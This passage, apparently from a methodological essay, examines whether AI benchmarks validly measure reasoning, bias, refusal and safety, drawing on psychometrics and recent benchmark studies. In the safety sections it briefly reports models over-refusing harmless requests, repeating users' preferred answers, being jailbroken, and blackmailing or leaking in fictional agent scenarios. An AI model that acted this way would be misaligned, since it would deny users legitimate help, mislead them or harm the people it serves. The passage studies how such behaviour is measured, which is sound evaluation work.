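A defender of the causal account could accept the second step and conclude that nobody should talk about measuring abilities in models. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead say that an ability is a pattern of behavior. But a model's behavior on one kind of task does not cause its behavior on another, so Freiesleben thinks this weaker causal account would amount to a network account.

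The argument is better as advice about validation than as an account of validity. If nobody can yet tell whether a reasoning ability causes the scores, nobody knows whether the benchmark is valid in Borsboom's sense, but his definition could still be right. Freiesleben can accept this point without changing much of his position, because he is mostly giving researchers a method and he cites proposals to combine the accounts.

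His method starts with a network, before anyone writes a benchmark. For reasoning, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Researchers build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. They then combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning and check whether it relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. For example, the average should rise with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence.

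#### Are correlations enough?

Freiesleben replies to Borsboom's complaint about correlations that if abilities do cause scores, they will produce observable correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. If they don't, a good fit still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms.

The first part is nearly right, but causes do not always produce the expected correlations. As Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Correlations also depend on which models the researcher compares. Suppose ability has a variance of 1 among all models and a benchmark adds random error with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between score and ability is √(1/1.25), or 0.89. Among the leading models, where ability has a variance of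 only 0.1, it is √(0.1/0.35), or 0.53, even though the benchmark responds to ability in the same way.

The second part of the reply has a bigger drawback than Freiesleben suggests. A correlation can fail when the causes behind it change. For example, thunder usually indicates lightning, but a recording of thunder doesn't. An evaluator who doesn't know the causes therefore has little reason to expect a correlation to continue when developers change how they train models.

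Freiesleben has a better answer to the worry that a network can't single out one property. Researchers can easily give a model any number of tests, while psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens, so networks for models can be much richer. A richer network should rule out many alternatives, though not a shared cause such as the amount of training, which could raise scores on every test.

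#### A human theory for a different kind of system

Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning people expect, but accepts that models may turn out to need a different network. These positions are in tension. If researchers keep the human network, a model that reasons well in an unfamiliar way will fail because it does not resemble a person. If they revise the network to fit models, "reasoning" no longer means quite what people expect.

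The problem is manageable if some relations matter more to the meaning than others. Most people wouldn't say that a model can reason if it can never draw a conclusion from premises, but they might accept that a model with a poor working memory reasons well, especially if it can write things down.

Some studies suggest that models show this combination, and Freiesleben gives it as an example of a mismatch between theory and data. However, the theory describes correlations across a population, so one uneven model does not refute it, just as one tall, light person does not refute the correlation between height and weight. A weak correlation between reasoning and working memory across many models would be better evidence against the theory.

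#### When a prediction fails

If researchers did find such a weak correlation, they would still have to work out what was wrong. Their prediction of a stronger correlation would have assumed that the theory is right, that the benchmarks measure what they should, and that the study was sound. The result would show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

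Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because the design of AI benchmarks is still immature. Cronbach and Meehl advised more generally that researchers consider how much independent support the theory and the test each have. A simple calculation shows how much this support matters. Suppose the study was sound, and the prediction is certain to succeed if both theory and benchmark are right but has the same chance of failing in every other case. Suppose also that the researcher's confidence in the theory is independent of their confidence in the benchmark.

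| | Confidence before | Confidence after the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported theory | 90% | 78% |
| Benchmark | 60% | 13% |
| | | |
| Doubtful theory | 50% | 29% |
| Benchmark | 60% | 43% |

Nearly all the blame falls on the benchmark when the theory is well supported, but the doubtful theory ends up less credible than the benchmark. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is well supported as a theory of people but much less so as a theory of models, so Freiesleben's advice is weakest where researchers apply human theories to models.

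Researchers can make progress by changing one assumption at a time. If results from several independently built benchmarks all contradict the same prediction, the theory is more likely to be wrong than the benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl added that researchers who change the theory or the test after a failure must collect new data, since otherwise they may only be fitting the theory to the old results.

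#### Could interpretability supply the causes?

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior, might provide the evidence that Borsboom's account requires. Freiesleben is unconvinced so far. The successes he cites are mostly narrow, such as finding mechanisms for Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition. He argues that nothing comparable exists for an ability as broad as reasoning.

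The approach is promising in principle, because researchers can run experiments on models they could never run on people. Cronbach and Meehl describe a finding that patients did worse on a maze test after brain surgery, but not on ordinary verbal tests. The researcher took this as evidence that the maze was a better measure of planning. With a model, researchers can disable one component, see which scores fall, then restore it. If disabling it hurt performance on many kinds of reasoning problem but did not affect factual recall, that would be good evidence that the scores depend on something involved in reasoning.

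Showing that a model needs a particular internal component to do well on a test would not yet meet Borsboom's condition, which concerns differences between test-takers. Two models might both need the component but score differently only because one knows more mathematics. Researchers would have to show that differences in the component explain the differences in the models' scores, which is harder when the models have different internal designs.

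Interpretability researchers would need to decide which problems count as reasoning before they could call anything a reasoning mechanism, and that decision would require something like a nomological network. Interpretability could therefore test and correct such a network but not replace it. Researchers might also find a dozen unrelated mechanisms for different kinds of problem. On the causal account, a benchmark could then be valid for some of the narrower abilities those mechanisms produce, but there might be no single property called "reasoning" for it to measure.

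### A questionnaire about nothing

Many psychologists check a new questionnaire by testing whether people answer its items consistently, whether a few underlying factors can account for the answers, and whether the total score correlates with other measures. In 2017 Andrew Maul published three studies in which questionnaires about nothing passed such checks. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes these studies.

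In the first study, Maul took eight items about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the key word with "gavagai", a nonsense word Quine invented. The 400 participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". In the second study he used filler text in imitation Latin, and in the third the items were only numbers.

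| Study | Items | Internal consistency (alpha) | Shared variation that the factors explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentences about "gavagai" | 0.91 | 99%, with two correlated factors |
| 2 | Imitation Latin | 0.96 | 92%, with one factor |
| 3 | No statements | 0.96 | 98%, with one factor |

Scores on the gavagai questionnaire also correlated 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire about intelligence, and 0.09 with agreeableness and with openness. The last two were statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

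The formula for alpha helps to explain the results. If a questionnaire has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, then in its standardized form

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.56 give an alpha of 0.91. The formula doesn't depend on what the items mean, so any habit that makes people answer them alike will raise alpha.

In *How to Measure Nothing*, Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) agree with most of Maul's recommendations but doubt that he measured nothing. Participants may have given "gavagai" a meaning of their own and answered accordingly. Eight nearly identical items will then produce consistent answers even if no two people have the same meaning in mind. Items on real questionnaires differ more, and researchers often have to rewrite or drop some before the results look good. Rhemtulla and her coauthors would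 have found Maul's results much more damning if he had gotten them with items picked at random from different questionnaires.

Arias and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the gavagai study with 610 people and asking whether they had given the word a meaning. Of these, 81.3% had, and their answers were structured very differently from the others'. In a second study, 548 people responded to seven invented adjectives. A standard factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, but a closer analysis found three separate groups: one mostly chose the middle of the scale, one mostly disagreed, and one answered more or less at random. The model had represented these three habits of answering as differences in the amount of a single trait.

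Maul's results show that the standard checks can detect whether answers are consistent with each other but not why, and the reason may have nothing to do with the property the questionnaire is named after. The gavagai questionnaire would not have passed Cronbach and Meehl's test, because there is no theory of gavagai from which to derive predictions. Cronbach and Meehl also warned in 1955 that high internal consistency can even lower validity. The same caution applies to benchmarks, since an evaluator who writes 500 variations on one puzzle will probably get very consistent scores, whatever ability the puzzle requires.

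*Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined* (2024), a commentary on Maul's paper, points out that institutions rely on such checks to justify using questionnaires to hold schools accountable. It criticizes Maul for discussing validation mainly as a scholarly activity, apart from how people intend to use the results.

### Valid for what?

Larroulet Philippi argues that even if validity depends on causes, an instrument is valid only for a purpose, not in general. The argument starts with how strong the causal link has to be. If all differences in the property must affect the score, and nothing else may, almost no test is valid. A test with a finite number of questions cannot register every small difference in ability, and people's moods affect their scores. But if any effect is enough, far too many tests are valid. For example, if intelligence slightly raises people's incomes, and income affects how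 much they travel for pleasure, a survey of holiday travel would be a valid measure of intelligence.

One of Borsboom's own examples has the same problem. He notes that height and weight correlate at about 0.80 and says that nobody can validly measure height with bathroom scales. But taller people weigh more partly because they are taller, so differences in height cause differences in the scales' readings. Read literally, his definition makes the scales a valid measure of height.

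Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the scales are valid for height but not very good. Larroulet Philippi doubts that separating validity from quality is useful. The distinction has some use, because the two faults need different remedies. Adding questions will help if a score reflects ability plus a lot of random noise, but not if ability has no effect on the score. Still, people normally call a test valid to recommend it, and a slight causal effect is not enough reason to recommend a test.

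No threshold in between would work for every purpose. The Hamilton scale for depression has 17 questions, including some about sleep. It may be good enough for comparing how common depression is in two regions. But it can mislead someone testing a new drug, because a sleeping pill could improve the score without relieving depression.

Researchers also cannot always rank tests from less to more valid. Suppose 10 out of 100 models can carry out a dangerous task. Test A flags all 10, but also 18 of the other 90. Test B flags only 8 of the 10, but none of the other 90. A company that wants to show that its model lacks the ability should use test A, because every model it doesn't flag lacks the ability. A critic who wants to show that the model has the ability should use test B.

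Larroulet Philippi considers whether a measure of causal strength could settle which test is better. The measure adds the share of cases that a test correctly identifies to the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, and subtracts 1. Test A gets 1 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8, and test B gets 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. The tie is no help to someone who has to choose between them. (Larroulet Philippi's own example uses three tests that all get zero. It is less persuasive, because a test with a causal strength of zero is useless for any purpose.)

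Under this argument, a test's validity is still a matter of fact, because people can be right or wrong about whether the test serves a stated purpose.

#### Guiding research and certifying a level

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* applies a similar idea to AI benchmarks. A benchmark works as a compass if it helps researchers tell whether they are making progress, and as a certificate if it shows that a system has reached the level required for some use. Critics who call benchmarks broken are usually objecting to their use as certificates, while researchers who defend them are usually defending their use as compasses.

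A benchmark can rank models consistently without predicting their accuracy on new data. On a new ImageNet test set, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order barely changed. Suppose one model scores 90% on an old test and another scores 80%, and both lose 12 points on a new one. A researcher who wants to know which model is better gets the same answer from both tests. A regulator who requires 75% would approve both models on the old test, but only the first on the new one.

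Using a benchmark only to rank models also requires evidence. Koyejo treats the ImageNet result as proof that rankings can stay the same when the test changes, not that they always will. If some developers train their models more heavily for a benchmark than others do, the ranking may be wrong even when every score is accurate.

The two uses also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. Researchers who misread a compass may waste a round of training, but they chose the risk and can try again. A wrong certificate may harm users who had no say in the measurement. A company can run a small trial before it relies on a score, whereas a regulator often has to decide before a system is in use. Certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo knows of no general certificate for AI systems that people can use for almost anything.

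## Testing a metric by what it correlates with

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Psychologists call this agreement *convergent evidence*. It is not enough by itself, because the same models may also do well on history trivia. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that if mathematics benchmarks agree no better with each other than with trivia, there are no grounds for saying they measure a specifically mathematical ability. Showing that they do also requires *discriminant evidence*, which is weaker agreement between metrics of different properties.

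Collecting this evidence takes much less theory than building a nomological network. A researcher needs only a table of scores and a view about which metrics should correlate. But two sets of scores can also correlate because researchers obtained them in the same way.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate a property from the method of measuring it. The researcher measures each of several properties, or "traits", by several methods and puts all the correlations in a table called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

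Suppose a researcher tests many models for reasoning and honesty. One pair of tests uses multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The other pair uses open questions, and a second language model marks the answers. The correlations here are invented.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Reasoning, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Reasoning, judge | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
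| Honesty, judge | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The two tests of honesty correlate at only 0.35, and so do the two tests of reasoning, but tests of different traits correlate at 0.70 when they share a method. A model's reasoning score from the judge therefore predicts its honesty score from the same judge better than its honesty score on the multiple-choice test does. The scores depend more on the method than on the trait. For example, a judge that favors long answers would raise a wordy model's scores for both traits.

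A simple model shows by how much. Assume that each score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the tests, one for the trait, one for the method, and random error. If every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the variance of the parts they share:

- common = 0.20
- common + trait = 0.35
- common + method = 0.70

The trait therefore accounts for 15% of the variation in each score, the method for 50%, and the common part for 20%. The remaining 15% is error. We can't tell from this calculation what the common part is. It could be a general ability, a real connection between reasoning and honesty, or something the two methods share.

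### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. These benchmarks do not form a complete matrix, because nobody designed them to test every property by every method, and none is universally accepted as a valid standard for checking the others. They therefore sorted the 56 benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, mostly by what the designers said they measured. They then compared the correlations within and between these groups.

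They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale, so the ranking meant little. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in an earlier study called HELM, apparently because models were losing marks for the form of their answers. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, require a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. The comparison with HELM could easily have missed other faulty benchmarks, since two random rankings of three models match one time in six.

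For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities, and many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of harmful content had correlations near or below zero. A company that used one benchmark to choose the least biased model could easily have chosen a different model with another benchmark.

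The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They agreed with each other, but benchmarks of the same capability agreed no better than benchmarks of different capabilities, except for summarization. A knowledge benchmark predicted how models would rank on a reasoning benchmark about as well as another reasoning benchmark did.

#### One trait or two?

Rankings discard most of the data, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the marks and predicted them with the Rasch model from item response theory. They did this once with a single trait level for each AI model across both benchmarks, and again with a separate level for each benchmark. If the benchmarks depend on different traits, separate levels should predict the hidden marks better.

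They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table has the average gain from using separate levels.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate trait levels |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
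| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating knowledge and reasoning as one trait reduces accuracy less than treating two reasoning benchmarks as one trait does. The item-level results and the rankings therefore both indicate that these benchmarks do not measure knowledge and reasoning separately.

Correlations between items can also expose a problem within a single benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyzed a part of bAbI that tests basic deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. If the items measured only deduction, it should not matter which animal is the answer. But when the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, items with the same answer tended to end up together. All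 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models may simply have been more likely to name a wolf as something to fear.

#### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Refusal benchmarks contain dangerous requests, and over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that may look dangerous. When both were scored so that higher is better, the average correlation between the two kinds of benchmark was −0.42. Designers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss, so Desai and colleagues count this as a case where two labels do refer to different things.

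A single trait, general readiness to refuse, could also explain the result. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusal and zero for over-refusal, and a model that refuses nothing gets the opposite scores, so this trait would push the two scores in opposite directions. The large gain in the table does not rule this out, because the single-trait version cannot represent an inverse relationship. The researchers reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks for this reason before comparing them with capability benchmarks. If they did not also reverse the over-refusal scores, a single trait could have produced the gain of 0.062.

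But if models differed only in how readily they refuse, the correlation between the two scores would be close to −1. It is −0.42, so models could also differ considerably in how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, the ability users would most want to know about. Reporting both scores gives some idea of this ability, which neither score does alone.

### Does the format matter more than the property?

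Desai and colleagues tested for method effects in two ways. In the first, they used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and open answers marked by a judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judged and unjudged, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

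This looks like the invented matrix, but the evidence is weaker. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in the regression, only the refusal benchmarks used a judge, and all but one of them did. A reasoning benchmark and a comprehension benchmark therefore counted as sharing a format but not a concept, and they would correlate strongly if both depended on general ability, whatever the effect of judges. The most informative case is the one refusal benchmark that used multiple choice. Its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal benchmarks, as we would expect from a method effect, but this is only one benchmark.

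The second test is more convincing. Several bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores on one benchmark should correlate more strongly with gender scores on another than with race scores on the same benchmark. Instead, gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than different benchmarks' scores for the same group, by 0.72 on average. A general tendency toward prejudice could explain why gender and race scores correlate, but it should also have made different benchmarks agree.

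#### Who is strong?

BBQ is a widely used benchmark of social bias. In one of its items, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". Nothing in the text settles the question, so "not answerable" is correct. A model might choose John because of a stereotype about men, or because it is bad at working out what follows from a text.

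Accuracy does not separate these causes. Suppose that on 100 such items one model wrongly picks the man 20 times, while another wrongly picks the man 10 times and the woman 10 times. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first favors one sex. BBQ also has a bias score that accounts for the direction of the errors, but developers more often report accuracy.

The benchmark also includes questions that the text does answer, and BBQ-accuracy averages the scores on the two kinds. A model that follows the stereotype unless the text rules it out would get 0% on the ambiguous questions and 100% on the others. A model that always says "not answerable" would get 100% on the ambiguous questions and 0% on the others, so both models would average 50%.

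It is therefore not surprising that BBQ-accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in absolute correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ's items are better evidence than this difference, because bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that even a valid one could fail to correlate with the rest. Desai and colleagues report that, of the bias benchmarks they studied, developers used only BBQ-accuracy when releasing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

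Most of these findings do not depend on a particular generation of models. When the researchers split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21.

### Safety scores that track capability

The suspicion that some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability is not new. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) put 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 71% of the variation in chat models' scores. They used it as a capability score and correlated it with safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer.

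| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

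For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They describe some safety research areas as cases of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names.

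"Safetywashing" examines whether a developer could raise a safety score just by making a model more capable. WMDP scores have a correlation of −0.88 with capability, which rules that out, so the paper considers WMDP safe from safetywashing. For construct validity, though, the sign of the correlation matters less than its strength, and WMDP is tied to capability at least as closely as ETHICS is. This is acceptable in a test of dangerous knowledge but would be a flaw in a test of a model's willingness to help terrorists.

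#### When the formula brings in accuracy

Sometimes a metric correlates with another measure because of its formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, one common calibration metric, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20.

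Suppose a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second does not depend on confidence and shrinks as *p* rises from 50% toward 100%. A model that is right 80% of the time with a stated confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. A model that is right 95% of the time with a stated confidence of 85% is less well calibrated, yet gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The Brier score can still help compare ways of calibrating a single model, whose accuracy stays roughly the same, but across models it rewards accuracy.

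#### Later checks

Later research supports the claim that some safety benchmarks track capability, but not that safety benchmarks do so in general. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score for about 20 models that act as agents. The score correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models, if anything, behaved worse in those scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to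 0.34 and the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16.

Such shifts are a reason to distrust correlations from a handful of models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

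They also found good convergent evidence for one narrow property, compliance with harmful requests. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after the researchers adjusted for the capability score. The two tests use different tasks and scoring procedures, but their methods overlap because both use OpenAI language models as graders. With 19 models tested, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

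Petrova and Burden (2026) reached a very different conclusion about safety as a whole in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as honesty, accepting correction and resisting manipulation. One component accounted for 60% of the variation in the scores, and they interpret it as a general alignment factor. It correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the two share about half of their variance (0.72² = 0.52).

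Safety benchmarks may have barely agreed in one study and nearly all agreed in the other because the studies measured safety differently. Desai's team used 39 benchmarks from many designers, in several formats. Petrova and Burden measured all 37 behaviors by one method, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they had 37 traits and one method, so their data can't distinguish a general alignment factor from a general tendency to please that judge. People's ratings of 50 conversations correlated at 0.84 with the judge's, which is evidence that the judge wasn't purely arbitrary, but the people and the judge mostly disagreed about which specific faults had occurred. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may train models for many good behaviors at once, which would make the scores rise together even if the behaviors had no common basis. Scoring the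 same behaviors with a different judge, and some of them without any judge, would test whether the agreement comes from pleasing the judge. Training a model on one behavior and checking whether the others improve would test whether it comes from training the behaviors together.

### General ability and model size

A defender of capability benchmarks can reply that reasoning and knowledge scores overlap because both depend on a general ability. Desai and colleagues accept that their analysis does not account for this. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring height is not measuring vocabulary. Similarly, the overlap in scores does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, since they could be different properties that developers have improved together. But because these benchmarks fail to separate the two,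 they cannot support a claim that a model is better at reasoning in particular.

Sorting items more finely may separate the two. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four groups of items in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. One group seemed to require formal, multi-step reasoning, and another seemed to require recall. Models' scores on the reasoning group correlated more strongly with two hard science and mathematics benchmarks than their scores on the recall group did. These labels came from GPT-5, with human revision, so the evidence is only suggestive.

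Model size may play the part that age plays in the example of the children. One way to allow for it is to calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what size predicts. If *r* is the correlation between two benchmarks, and each correlates with the logarithm of model size at *s*, the partial correlation is

(*r* − *s*²) / (1 − *s*²).

Suppose each benchmark's correlation with model size, *s*, is 0.8. If an algebra benchmark and a trivia benchmark correlate at 0.64, their partial correlation controlling for size is 0, so size accounts for all of the correlation between them. If two algebra benchmarks correlate at 0.80, their partial correlation is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, so they have something in common besides their correlation with size.

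Subtracting the effect of model size can discard part of the ability the researcher wants to measure. A larger model may score higher on an algebra test because it is better at algebra.

Kearns treats a language model's size as a cause of its capabilities, rather than as a rival explanation for its scores or a nuisance to subtract. Psychologists' usual factor models explain scores by hidden abilities plus measurement error. They leave out size, so when they are applied to language models, the largest "ability" they find may mostly be a stand-in for it. Computer scientists' scaling laws predict scores from size but ignore measurement error, so researchers who use them can mistake the quirks of particular benchmarks for capabilities. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches, so that size influences capabilities, and capabilities produce the scores, with some error.

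Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from a public leaderboard. The structured model fitted the scores better than the factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and it did not have the factor model's single dominant factor, which seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model did.

So a factor that seems to explain most of the variation in scores is not necessarily a general ability, because it can disappear when the statistical model accounts for size separately. But not every general factor is just an effect of size. In an earlier study of 591 models that Kearns discusses, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and the number of parameters explained only a quarter of the differences in that factor. A better statistical fit also does not prove that the remaining factors should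 be given names such as "reasoning". The method is also hard to apply to leading commercial models whose developers do not publish their size.

### Properties made of unrelated parts

The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color. Desai and colleagues mention it as an exception to the idea that measures of the same property should correlate. Its five parts need not correlate because, at least for the purposes of the score, they make up the baby's condition rather than all being effects of it.

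Statisticians distinguish *common-cause* properties from *composites* of this kind. If a common cause produces several indicators, they should correlate, and dropping one changes little except the precision of the measurement. The indicators that make up a composite may be unrelated, and dropping one changes the property being measured. For example, removing breathing from the Apgar score would make it a different and much worse score, even if the other four signs correlated well.

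Safety in general is probably closer to a composite of several properties. A model can protect private information and still discriminate against some job applicants, so protecting privacy isn't enough to make it safe. A weak correlation between privacy and bias benchmarks is therefore not evidence against either benchmark. Even refusal may be a composite, if some benchmarks focus on weapons and others on hate speech.

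Evaluators who call a property a composite still have to give evidence. They have to say which parts belong to it and how much weight each one gets, and check that the total is useful for its purpose, as doctors can check whether babies with low Apgar scores need help. They also can't use one part as a proxy for the whole. For example, someone who explains the disagreement between two bias benchmarks by saying that bias has many parts can't then report BBQ-accuracy alone as a measure of bias.

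### When safety really does need capability

Some kinds of safety depend on capability. A model cannot warn anyone that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed if it does not know that they do. A correlation between safety and capability may therefore be a fact about the world rather than a flaw in the benchmark. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, and add that such systems could do more harm in the wrong hands.

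Whether the correlation is a problem depends on the claim. If a developer says a new model repeats fewer misconceptions, a higher score on TruthfulQA is evidence for that, even if the whole improvement came from making the model larger. If the developer says a new safety technique caused the improvement, the higher score is not enough. The developer would have to apply the technique to one of two otherwise identical models and compare their scores.

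A less capable model can also get a better safety score. AgentHarm, for example, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores for scientific knowledge, scored as the safest on AgentHarm. The score does not show whether the model refused the tasks or failed at them.

Wang's team found that equally capable models differed in safety more than they should if safety were just capability. After the researchers adjusted for capability, the company that made a model still accounted for about 34% of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% on resisting jailbreaks. The comparison covered only seven companies, some with just three models, and the researchers measured capability with two tests of knowledge, which do not capture all of it. Even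 so, differences of that size suggest that how a company trains its models affects these kinds of safety apart from its effect on capability.

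## Cases where the score and the property come apart

Correlations can show that two benchmarks depend on something in common, but not whether it is the property the benchmarks are named after. An evaluator can investigate this more directly by looking for cases where either the score or the property could change while the other stays the same.

### The horse that did sums

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A panel of experts found no trickery, and Hans gave right answers even to strangers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions without knowing the answers, and Hans got nearly all of them wrong. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. People who knew the answer tensed as they counted the taps and relaxed very slightly when Hans reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop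 when he saw them relax.

Pfungst showed that the horse's score could change while its arithmetic ability stayed the same. Messick called this fault *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the target property. Conversely, if Hans had really learned to add, his score with a questioner who knew the answers would hardly have risen, because he was already getting nearly everything right. Psychologists use the term *construct underrepresentation* when a test leaves out part of the property, so that the property can change without affecting the score.

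An AI benchmark score can change even when the system being tested has not. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which agents dealt with shoppers played by a language model. The same agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. A score that is already close to the maximum can also stay nearly the same while models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which barely separated the top models any more.

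A simple model shows how the two faults combine. Suppose the property is the sum of a part that the test covers and a part that it misses, and the score is the sum of the covered part and something irrelevant. If these three parts are independent and have variances *c*, *m* and *i*, the correlation between score and property is

*c* / √((*c* + *m*)(*c* + *i*)).

With *c* = 0.6 and *m* = *i* = 0.4, the correlation is 0.60. Removing the irrelevant part would raise it to 0.77, while adding questions that cover the missing part would raise it to 0.85. From the 0.60 alone, the evaluator can't tell which fault to repair, or even that there are two. The separation test can be used to identify them, because each half tests for a different fault.

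Almost any proxy fails the test if "could" includes every imaginable case. A thermometer would show the same temperature in a hot room as in a cold one if someone had replaced the mercury with painted glass. The evaluator should therefore consider only the systems and conditions that the claim covers. Someone using a thermometer at home can ignore the possibility of painted glass, but anyone comparing language models has to check whether one of them was trained on the benchmark answers.

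### Passing without the mechanism

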